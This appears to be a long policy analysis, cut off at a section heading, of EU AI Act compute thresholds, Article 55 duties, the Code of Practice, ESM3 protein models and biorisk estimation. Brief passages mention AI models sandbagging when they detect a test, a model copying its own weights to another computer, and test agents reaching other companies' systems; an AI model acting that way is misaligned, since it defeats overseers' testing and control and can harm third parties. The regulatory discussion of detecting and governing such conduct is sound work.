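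Their rule for combined models is also generous to providers, because it counts only the largest model. A developer that merges ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one mixture-of-experts model would count 10^25 FLOP, not the sum of 10^26. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide computation, but they have seen no evidence of this.

### The case for using compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* that compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying the general-purpose models that deserve further scrutiny. Heim also co-wrote the report for the Joint Research Centre, so the two works are not fully independent.

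The compute threshold's most practical advantage is that developers can tell early whether a model will exceed it. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know one to three weeks before the main training run, but add that a regulator can learn little about the model's risks at that stage.

Outsiders can also check the figure to some extent. Cloud companies record how much computing their customers use, and a model that performs unusually well for its reported compute would give a regulator reason to investigate. It is unclear, though, whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand those companies' records.

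Compute is clearly related to capability, as it must be to be useful for this purpose. Across 231 language models that Erben and colleagues cite, those with more training compute were generally better at predicting the next token, which is what the main phase of training teaches a model to do. The research institute Epoch AI has used this relationship to estimate models' compute from their benchmark scores. When it tested this on models whose compute was already known, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, a fairly small error given that the models ranged from under 10^24 to almost 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

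One of those test models, the Chinese Qwen-2.5 72B, also shows how the threshold can miss a model that performs like those above it. It took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but its scores suggested 1.5 × 10^25.

### Why compute is becoming a weaker guide to capability

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Erben and colleagues cite GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning on which a model once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Researchers raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68% with specialised extra training that took about 2% as much compute as its original training. Small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects, so this is better evidence about narrow skills than about general ability.

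However, narrow skills matter a great deal for systemic risk. A regulator worried about biological weapons or cyberattacks wants to know how well a model performs a few particular tasks. According to Erben and colleagues, compute predicts a model's average performance over many tasks but does not reliably predict its performance on any single one.

Reasoning models add to the problem. DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and used about a fifth of R1's training compute on a later phase that taught the model to reason step by step. This phase produced a disproportionately large improvement. If the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 made up the other four-fifths, the total for R1 was about 4.1 × 10^24, still less than half of the threshold.

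Such models also do more computation each time someone uses them. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 10^14 operations to write an answer of 500 tokens. If it first works through 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about a hundred times as many, and it may solve a problem that it would otherwise get wrong. The extra computation does not change its training compute. For this reason, Epoch AI gave up on estimating the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from their benchmark scores.

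Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* also questions the inference from capability to risk, a problem that better accounting for distillation or reasoning would not fix. Cohere, an AI company, has a commercial interest in how governments regulate models, but the objection is sound.

Developers have mostly used efficiency gains to train bigger models instead of spending less, so the most advanced models have stayed above the threshold. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) notes that 10^25 FLOP captured every frontier model in July 2025. The models most likely to fall below the threshold are those slightly behind the frontier, which can now do what the best models did a year or two earlier. The threshold is therefore better at identifying the leading models than at identifying every model with a dangerous ability.

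### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that might have. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the number is certainly higher now.

Many of the estimates are rough. Epoch AI gives a figure for 25 of the 33 models and rates only nine as high-precision. Its estimate for Claude 3 Opus, based on benchmark scores, is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An overestimate by a factor of 2.2, the average error for this method, would mean the model is below the threshold.

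The 33 models come from only 12 developers. OpenAI made about eight of them, and the French company Mistral made two. A law that places duties on providers may therefore apply to only a dozen firms while covering dozens of models.

Both numbers are likely to grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. In its own work on model counts, Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time.

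### Whether to raise the number

France asked for a new threshold before the duties on providers had begun. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reports that the French government wanted it by 2 August 2025. By that summer, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Mistral is the only EU company on Epoch AI's list, and its two models are estimated at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 would exclude both.

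heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* reports that the German government asked in October 2025 for criteria beyond computing power. Such criteria would not necessarily help local firms, since a capability test could cover an efficient model that is now below the threshold.

Independent experts want a change for a different reason. Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They think 10^25 FLOP may have been the right threshold when the Act passed but could soon cover many models that are no longer among the most advanced.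 They asked the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, and explore criteria other than compute.

The experts' argument is stronger than the two governments'. The governments' reason, relief for local firms, would apply even if those firms' models were dangerous. The experts rely on the Act itself, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. If the leading models use 50 times as much compute as the threshold, crossing it is no longer good evidence that a model's capabilities are comparable to theirs.

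Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the US state laws, reviewed twice a year. They want the threshold to identify roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also describe a threshold that moves automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. The table applies these options to the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a compute figure.

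| Threshold | Models at or above it |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, as now | 25 |
| 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Grok-3's estimated compute | 6 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 |

A moving threshold would save the Commission from arguing about each update. But one company's very large training run could remove several of its competitors' models from the category at once, and companies would have to plan around a threshold that depends on a rival's undisclosed training compute.

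Lowering the threshold is also defensible, depending on its purpose. Erben and colleagues ask whether the aim is to watch the newest models or to cover every model that reaches a particular level of ability. Training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. If it grows 4.5-fold a year, a threshold that follows the largest models has to rise from 10^25 to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in two years. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a threshold that follows ability has to fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP over the same period, which makes the first threshold about 180 times the second.

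The wording of the Act supports a threshold that moves with the most advanced models. But concern about biological weapons is a reason to keep covering models that could help make them, even after those models fall behind the frontier, because society can't adapt to that danger as easily as to some cyber risks.

Erben and colleagues also argue that a regulator can assess only a limited number of models. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The drafters of the Code of Practice had wanted 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. But the shortage is a weaker argument for a higher threshold than it appears, because the presumption makes each provider assess its own model first. The Commission could test the ten most worrying models itself and still require providers to assess the rest. If the threshold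 were raised to 10^26 FLOP, the Commission would also need staff to find and designate any dangerous model below it.

The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act under Article 51(3), but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, would have three months to object and could extend that period by another three. In July 2025, the Commission preferred to keep the question of an update separate from its wider plans to simplify digital rules, and it arranged to brief member states that September. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update by April 2026, although he expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

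### Measuring capability or reach instead

The Joint Research Centre published the compute report in October 2025 as one of six studies. It commissioned others on how to identify high-impact capabilities, what safety benchmarks can contribute, and reach as a criterion for systemic risk. All six give the views of outside experts, not the Commission's position.

Each of these measures would catch models that the compute threshold misses, but each becomes available later. A capability benchmark could identify an efficient model such as Qwen-2.5 72B. But the developer can only forecast the score until the model exists, and could train the model to do well or badly on a known test. Reach, such as the number of businesses that use a model, would identify a popular model of modest ability. But it can't be measured until after release, and it is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who needs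 only one copy.

These drawbacks are a reason to use the measures in sequence. The Commission could keep compute as an early warning, test capabilities once a model is finished, and look at reach once people are using it. Article 51 already allows the Commission to do all three.

### ESM3, a protein model far below the threshold

None of these changes would necessarily cover the most specialised models. Epoch AI looked for biological models above 10^25 FLOP and found none. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that at least one family of biological models should be subject to the same duties as the largest chatbots.

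ESM3 is a set of three models from the company EvolutionaryScale that work with a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function. A user supplies part of this information, such as a fragment of the sequence and a description of what the protein should do, and the model fills in the rest. Scientists can use it to screen thousands of possible proteins on a computer before making any. Qureshi and colleagues worry that someone could also use it to design a more harmful pathogen or one that evades vaccines.

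They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Partial help at several steps can substantially raise the overall chance of success. If an attacker had an independent 50% chance at each of the seven steps, the chance of completing all of them would be about 0.8%. Increasing four of those chances to 70% would raise the overall chance to 3%, nearly four times as high.

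Peppin and colleagues, whose 2025 work Qureshi and colleagues discuss, consider today's biological tools capable but unlikely to increase the risk of real attacks. An attacker still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill. If those obstacles reduce the overall chance of success to one in a million, the same help would raise it to only about four in a million. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis treats the practical obstacles as a single step, and that they judged each step from ESM3's documentation without running experiments. The analysis shows a plausible way ESM3 could help an attacker, but it doesn't measure how much ESM3 helps.

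### Whether a protein model can be "general-purpose"

Article 51 covers only general-purpose models, so ESM3 can't fall into the systemic-risk category, however dangerous it is, unless it meets the definition of a general-purpose model. The same limit applies when the Commission designates a model.

Qureshi and colleagues find support in the Act both for and against treating ESM3 as a general-purpose model. Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as displaying significant generality. Even the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters. Annex XIII also includes biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs. But Recital 99 gives models that generate text, audio, images or video as the typical example of a general-purpose model.

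The reference to biological sequences is the best evidence that legislators had models like ESM3 in mind, but it is not proof. They may have been thinking of a chatbot that can also read DNA, which would be general-purpose anyway.

The Commission's guidelines give less support for classifying ESM3 as a general-purpose model. Their indicative test is more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. The Commission chose language because it considers language more useful than any other kind of output for communicating, storing knowledge and reasoning. ESM3 instead produces amino-acid sequences and atomic coordinates. The guidelines also exclude models trained specifically to play chess or to model weather or physical systems, and a protein model is more like these than like a chatbot.

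Qureshi and colleagues reply that ESM3 is general within biology, since it can predict structures, label functions and design new proteins with little retraining for each task. This description is reasonable, but a regulator who accepted the argument would need to explain why a weather model that forecasts rain, wind and temperature is not general within meteorology. The guidelines allow case-by-case assessment, and the EU's Court of Justice could adopt the broader reading.

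Even then, a second obstacle would remain, because the Act compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 may be better than any chatbot at designing proteins, but it can't do most of what a chatbot does, and the Act does not specify whether excellence in one field is enough.

Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present and propose four remedies. The Commission could designate the model under a broad reading of the current definition, or revise its guidelines to drop the language test. Legislators could amend Article 51 so that a model no longer has to be general-purpose to count as a systemic risk. The EU could also use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The researchers see designation as the easiest short-term step and would combine it with new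 guidelines.

An amendment would take the longest but would be the cleanest solution. It would let the Commission regulate a dangerous protein model without claiming that it resembles a chatbot, and would leave harmless scientific models alone. Export controls would not stop someone inside the EU from misusing a model.

### What a lower threshold for biology would catch

Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, which avoided the question of whether they were general-purpose. That threshold would have covered only some of the three ESM3 models.

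Qureshi and colleagues give a figure of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens. The usual formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for one pass through that data, so the developers would have needed about 165 passes to reach the higher figure. The largest model, with 98 billion parameters, would need between two and three, so the figure almost certainly belongs to that model.

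The correction weakens part of the legal argument, because the smallest model is probably also below the 10^23 FLOP given in the Commission's guidelines. It matters even more for comparing the two thresholds. The largest ESM3 model was trained with about ten times the compute of the US threshold for biology and about a tenth of the EU's general threshold. EvolutionaryScale offers it only through an online service with safety filters. The smallest model, which anyone can download and run without those filters, is probably below both thresholds.

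Qureshi and colleagues are most concerned about the open version. The larger models should do better on hard tasks, but all three have the same core functions. A regulator relying on compute alone would need a threshold below 10^22 FLOP to cover the open version, and that threshold would also cover many ordinary research models. Restricting who can use such a model, the usual precaution, has little effect once people have their own copies.

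## What classification requires in the EU, and the first enforcement

The provider of a model in the systemic-risk category must assess how likely the model is to cause serious harm and how severe that harm could be. The provider also decides how much risk is acceptable, using criteria it writes itself. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and so far it has mainly asked companies for information.

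### The duties in Article 55

Article 55 of the AI Act gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four extra duties:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks that could come from developing, releasing or using it
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model, and the computers that hold it, against attackers

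These duties apply in addition to those for every general-purpose model, which Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence normally does not have to prepare the technical documentation. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* makes clear that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

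The Article 55 duties are also harder to meet for an open model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model. It can't do any of this for copies people have downloaded, and users can retrain those copies to remove the model's refusals, so the provider of an open model has to deal with most of the risk before release.

A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, whereas California's SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation.

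The Commission can take other steps before it fines a provider. According to Mondaq, it first requests information, tests the model itself if the answers are insufficient, and then requires the provider to correct the problem. In serious cases, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. This later deadline applies to Meta's Llama 3.1, which came out in 2024.

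### A voluntary code for meeting the duties

Article 55 does not explain how a provider should test a model or how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in many of the details.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. As of January 2026, Meta had declined to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties, but they must show the Commission that their own methods are good enough.

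The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence to the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The Commission could therefore still find that a signatory had broken the law.

### Identifying the risks and estimating them

Suppose a company that has signed the Code notifies the Commission on 1 March 2027 that it will train a model above the compute threshold. It has four weeks from the notification, until 29 March, to approve a safety framework that explains how it will assess and manage systemic risks. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

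The company then has to identify the model's systemic risks. The Code specifies four that every signatory must consider:

| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making a weapon easier to build or more destructive |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model |
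| Cyber offence | Enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. It assesses these against the Act's definition of systemic risk, including the disputed requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced models. It cannot use that requirement to exclude any of the four specified risks, because signatories have agreed to treat those as systemic.

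For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen and gathers evidence about them. Some of this evidence comes from outside the model, such as past incidents, expert opinion and what competing models can do. The rest comes from testing the model. The testers have to be at least as good at getting dangerous help from it as the attackers in the scenario. They also have to guard against a model that lowers its performance when it detects a test.

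Next, the company estimates the probability and severity of each harm. The version of the chapter published by the Future of Life Institute allows estimates as vague as a single word, such as "moderate", or as specific as a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros. A company could write "unlikely" for a probability of 1 in 50 or 1 in 50,000.

The AI Office would learn more from numbers, but they can also be vague. If the company estimated a 0.1% to 1% yearly chance of an attack causing €1 billion to €10 billion in damage, the expected harm could range from €1 million to €100 million a year.

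A model can therefore enter the category because of its training compute before anyone has estimated how likely or severe any harm would be. MetLife wanted its regulators to consider likelihood before they classified the company. Under the EU's rules, the provider must assess likelihood itself, after the model is classified.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The company makes its decision by comparing the model with the systemic risk tiers defined in its framework, and does not have to rely mainly on the risk estimate. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The company may also include risk estimates in its tiers.

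In practice, most tiers are likely to be capability thresholds, which Koessler and colleagues also favour for now. But they would derive the thresholds from a stated limit on risk. The Code does not require a numerical limit, though a company must justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable.

Suppose the company measures how often novices can plan the production of a known pathogen with the model's help. It sets its tiers at success rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. If a model reaches the 50% tier, the company will release it only with filters on dangerous questions and stronger protection against theft. With the new model, novices succeed 45% of the time.

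The company must add a safety margin before it can conclude that the model is below the 50% tier. The margin must allow for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that might fail. If the company's earlier tests understated its models' abilities by 10 percentage points, a margin of that size would put the new model at 55%, so the model would need the stricter safeguards.

The margin matters just as much if a company uses a probability. The model in the first section met a limit of 1 in 10,000 on its central estimate but not at the high end of its range, so it would fail if the margin covered the whole error. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin, so the company has to decide how much of the error to cover and defend its choice.

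A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must take steps such as withholding or recalling the model, and it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. California's SB 53 does not require this.

The safeguards can include filtering the training data, monitoring what users ask, training the model to refuse, and giving access only to vetted customers. They must withstand people who try to get round them. The company must also protect the model from theft by attackers at least as strong as a team of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Its defences against insiders must cover the model itself, which might copy its own weights to another computer.

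The Code reduces some duties for models that seem to add little risk. A provider can skip external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the process or that came out before the Code. The new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and must not create a materially different danger. This saves repeated work on nearly identical models. But the combined risk of these models could still be too high, as with any limit applied to each model separately.

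### What the AI Office receives

The company reports its conclusions to the AI Office in a Model Report. It has to explain why the risks are acceptable and what could make that justification fail. It also includes the test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's answers from each relevant test.

The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. In the example, the report is due by the release on 1 September. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report by then and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later, by 22 September, when millions of people might already be using the model.

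The public may see even less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

After release, the company must keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
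|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline is counted from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. A single death triggers the duty however the model contributed to it, while California's rule for single deaths is narrower.

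Near misses have no separate deadline, but a company must update its Model Report if a near miss seriously undermines its reasons for considering the model safe enough. It must also send a new report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

### Letting providers set their own tiers

The best argument for this arrangement is that it makes providers commit in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that providers choose how much risk to tolerate, but argues that fixed tiers stop them from adjusting this choice when they want to release a particular model.

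The commitment is weaker than it sounds, because a company can change its framework. It would have to record what it changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. If a company raised a tier just before releasing a model that would have crossed it, the AI Office would notice, but the public might not.

Providers also know more about their models than a regulator does, and they can revise a test faster than legislators can amend a law. If the Commission's small evaluation unit had to estimate every risk itself before any duties applied, it would probably assess only a few models.

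The company making the judgement has a conflict of interest, because it earns money if the model passes. The Code tries to limit this conflict by dividing responsibility within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes between overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. A company can show that it has divided these roles properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors the risks does not also run research or products, although that executive still works for a company that wants to sell the model.

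Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office has to enforce the law using definitions it has little power over. She points out that many of a provider's choices look technical but depend on values. For example, when OpenAI tested the capabilities of its model GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes because it assumed the model was able to help but unwilling.

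How a provider counts refusals can determine a model's tier. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. It scores 70% if refusals count as successes and 30% if they count as failures, so it could be above or below a 50% threshold. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which is more cautious, but another provider could count them as failures. Testing a version of the model without refusal training would avoid much of the problem, and the Code says evaluators should have access to such a version where it exists.

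Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which providers make such choices. Providers would remain free to choose but would have to explain each choice. The AI Office could then see whether one company's methods consistently produced lower scores than everyone else's.

Her proposal would make providers easier to compare, but it would not stop a provider from setting its tiers too high. The AI Office could also set a minimum standard for the four specified risks, such as a common test and a score above which certain safeguards are required. Companies could still set stricter tiers. A common standard would need regular updates, since models might soon score well on any published test. The experts who led drafting of the chapter have recommended reviewing it about every two years.

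### The first requests for information

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers.

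The requests came in two sets, one on safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the first set went to about ten companies with the most advanced models and the second to about 20. Mondaq reports that the copyright set alone went to more than 30 companies. According to Rhein-Zeitung, the Commission had confirmed more than 30 recipients for both sets together, which is closer to Virkkunen's figures.

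The experts wrote the safety chapter for 5 to 15 providers, and ten is also within that range. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Commission must therefore have a provisional view of which companies have such models, though it has not published the list that the Act requires.

According to Mondaq, a provider can be fined for ignoring a request for information about its model or for giving misleading answers. The document's title, "Simple request for information", could suggest that an answer was optional, as it is for some requests about AI systems, such as a chatbot built on a company's own model.

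In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests. She told the news agency dpa that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Under the Code, the company's own acceptance criteria are supposed to keep such a system off the market.

In early November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which AI agents being tested had reached other companies' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

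She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. This is a problem for the reporting rules because the deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A company with poor monitoring could report an incident long after it happened without missing a deadline, although it might be breaking its separate duty to keep track of incidents.

According to ECO, the AI Office was still analysing the answers to its first requests in November, and Virkkunen said it could open investigations. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a formal evaluation of a model under these rules. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. These steps could help it find problems that providers do not report.

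### Outside evaluators and evaluators inside the company

Virkkunen told ECO that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have external experts test them, but the Act is less strict than that. Its Recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The commitment to use independent evaluators comes from the Code, so a company that has not signed it could argue that testing by its own staff is enough.

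The Code also has an exception for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. They must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A company planning a 1 September release would have to start looking by about 7 July to fit in a 20-day call followed by a 20-day evaluation.

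An evaluator with a few weeks' access to a nearly finished model can see little of how the company trained or used it. On 27 November, the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation". The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes this as giving outside evaluators employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over a longer period.

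Embedded evaluators could check a company's choices as it makes them. They might notice that it had dropped a test with alarming results, or that its engineers were using a model with fewer safeguards than the released version. They could also become too close to the people they assess. The AI Office asks whether individual evaluators should rotate and whether they should have to wait before taking certain jobs.

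Paying evaluators is also difficult, because the Code requires an independent evaluator not to depend financially on the provider. An organisation that earned most of its income by placing staff inside one company would probably fail this requirement. Several providers could pay into a common fund, or the Commission could pay, but neither the Code nor the invitation settles who should.

The AI Office has also asked when a provider may delay or censor an evaluator's findings. The Code already addresses this for outside researchers who study a model after release. A provider generally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, unless publishing would materially increase the risk or there is a similarly exceptional reason.

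For now, companies decide how much access to give evaluators. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test its model Mythos 5.1 before release, then committed to embedded evaluators a few days later. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading companies. The January workshop will not create such a duty, but it could influence what the Commission treats as the state of the art, which signatories have agreed to follow.

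### Models that a company uses only internally

The duties clearly apply to a model that a company sells in the EU, but it is less clear whether they apply to one that only the company's own staff can use. Such a model can still do harm if someone steals it or if it attacks other companies' systems during a test.

Recital 97 gives the strongest support for covering internal models. In the edition published by Mishcon de Reya, it exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations.

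The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) interprets the recital this way, stating that the internal-use exemption is not available for a model with systemic risk. The structure of the Act supports this reading. A provider may have to notify the Commission before training starts, and Article 55 covers risks from developing a model as well as from releasing it. Recital 114 also calls for measures throughout a model's lifecycle.

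The case against applying the Act to unreleased models starts with its scope, which covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles. Recital 97 also excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before their release from the definition of a general-purpose model.

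The word "always" may also have a narrower meaning than it seems to. It follows a passage about models that a provider builds into a system that it then sells or puts into service. On a narrow reading, it means only that providers of such models cannot rely on the internal-use exemption, so a model that never becomes part of such a system would stay outside the Act.

The Act counts a company's own use of a system as putting it into service only if that use is in the EU. The table shows how the rules probably apply to an advanced model in five situations.

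| Situation | Do the duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Staff use a version of a model that is already on the EU market | Yes |
| Staff use an unreleased model for work that is essential to a service for EU customers | Yes, on the Commission's interpretation |
| Staff in the company's Paris office use an unreleased model for ordinary business | Probably |
| Staff in the US test a model that the company plans to release in the EU | Unclear before release |
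| Staff in the US use a model only for research, and the company never releases it | Probably not |

The second situation comes from the European Commission's published answers and covers internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. It could extend to an unreleased model that writes much of the software behind a company's chatbot, since the Commission could argue that the model is essential to the service. The company could reply that its engineers would otherwise have written the software.

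Signatories have accepted broader duties than the Act clearly imposes. Their frameworks must take account of models they are developing or using. Signatories must also run simpler tests throughout a model's lifecycle, protect unreleased weights, and stop developing or using a model if its risks are unacceptable. But a company has to send the AI Office a Model Report only when it puts a model on the market, so the office may never receive one for a model that is never released.

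The Commission has acted as though unreleased models fall within its remit. Its November questions were about incidents during tests, and its workshop invitation mentions "internal-only models" among the things evaluators might need to see. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) also says that the Commission's enforcement powers include evaluation before release. A company could answer such questions voluntarily and still argue in court that it was not obliged to.

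California's SB 53 is clearer about internal use, which its regular risk summaries cover. The EU's legislators could add a similar duty. Until they do, a company may owe the AI Office less information about a model it considers too dangerous to sell than about a safer model that it sells.

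## Biological weapons: estimating likelihood and severity in advance

OpenAI and Anthropic treat their most capable models as able to help people with only basic training make known biological weapons. In the largest public laboratory trial, AI did not measurably help such people finish the kind of work involved. But the trial used models from mid-2025 and was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The companies classified their models without a reliable estimate of how likely an attack is or how many people it would kill.

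### From a test score to a number of deaths

An analyst estimating the harm a model could do needs several steps to get from a test result to a death toll.

| Step | What the analyst needs to know | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether the model can answer expert questions | Written tests |
| Uplift | How much better a person does with the model than with other tools | Trials with volunteers |
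| A completed weapon | Whether that person could finish the whole process, including getting materials | Past cases, expert judgement |
| An attack | How many people would try, and how many of them someone would stop | Past cases, expert judgement |
| Deaths | Whether the disease would spread and how many people it would kill | Past epidemics, expert judgement |

Errors multiply from one step to the next. Suppose an analyst could be wrong by a factor of three either way at each of the last four steps. If the errors are independent, the final estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of nine. If they all go in the same direction, it could be wrong by a factor of 81.

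### High scores on virology tests

A model's knowledge is the easiest of these to measure, and the scores are high. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top virologists on it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most people the institute surveyed had not expected this until after 2030. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports a score of 56%, compared with an average of 22% for human experts.

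Such a score shows what the model can tell an expert, because experts write the questions and use the right technical terms. A novice may get much less out of the model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words.

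Researchers disagree about how much the need for tacit knowledge protects against biological weapons. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) warns that relying on this barrier may create a false sense of security. The paper discusses a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined individual can do some difficult laboratory work, but making an explosive is different from making a virus, and one success does not show how many others tried and failed.

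### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

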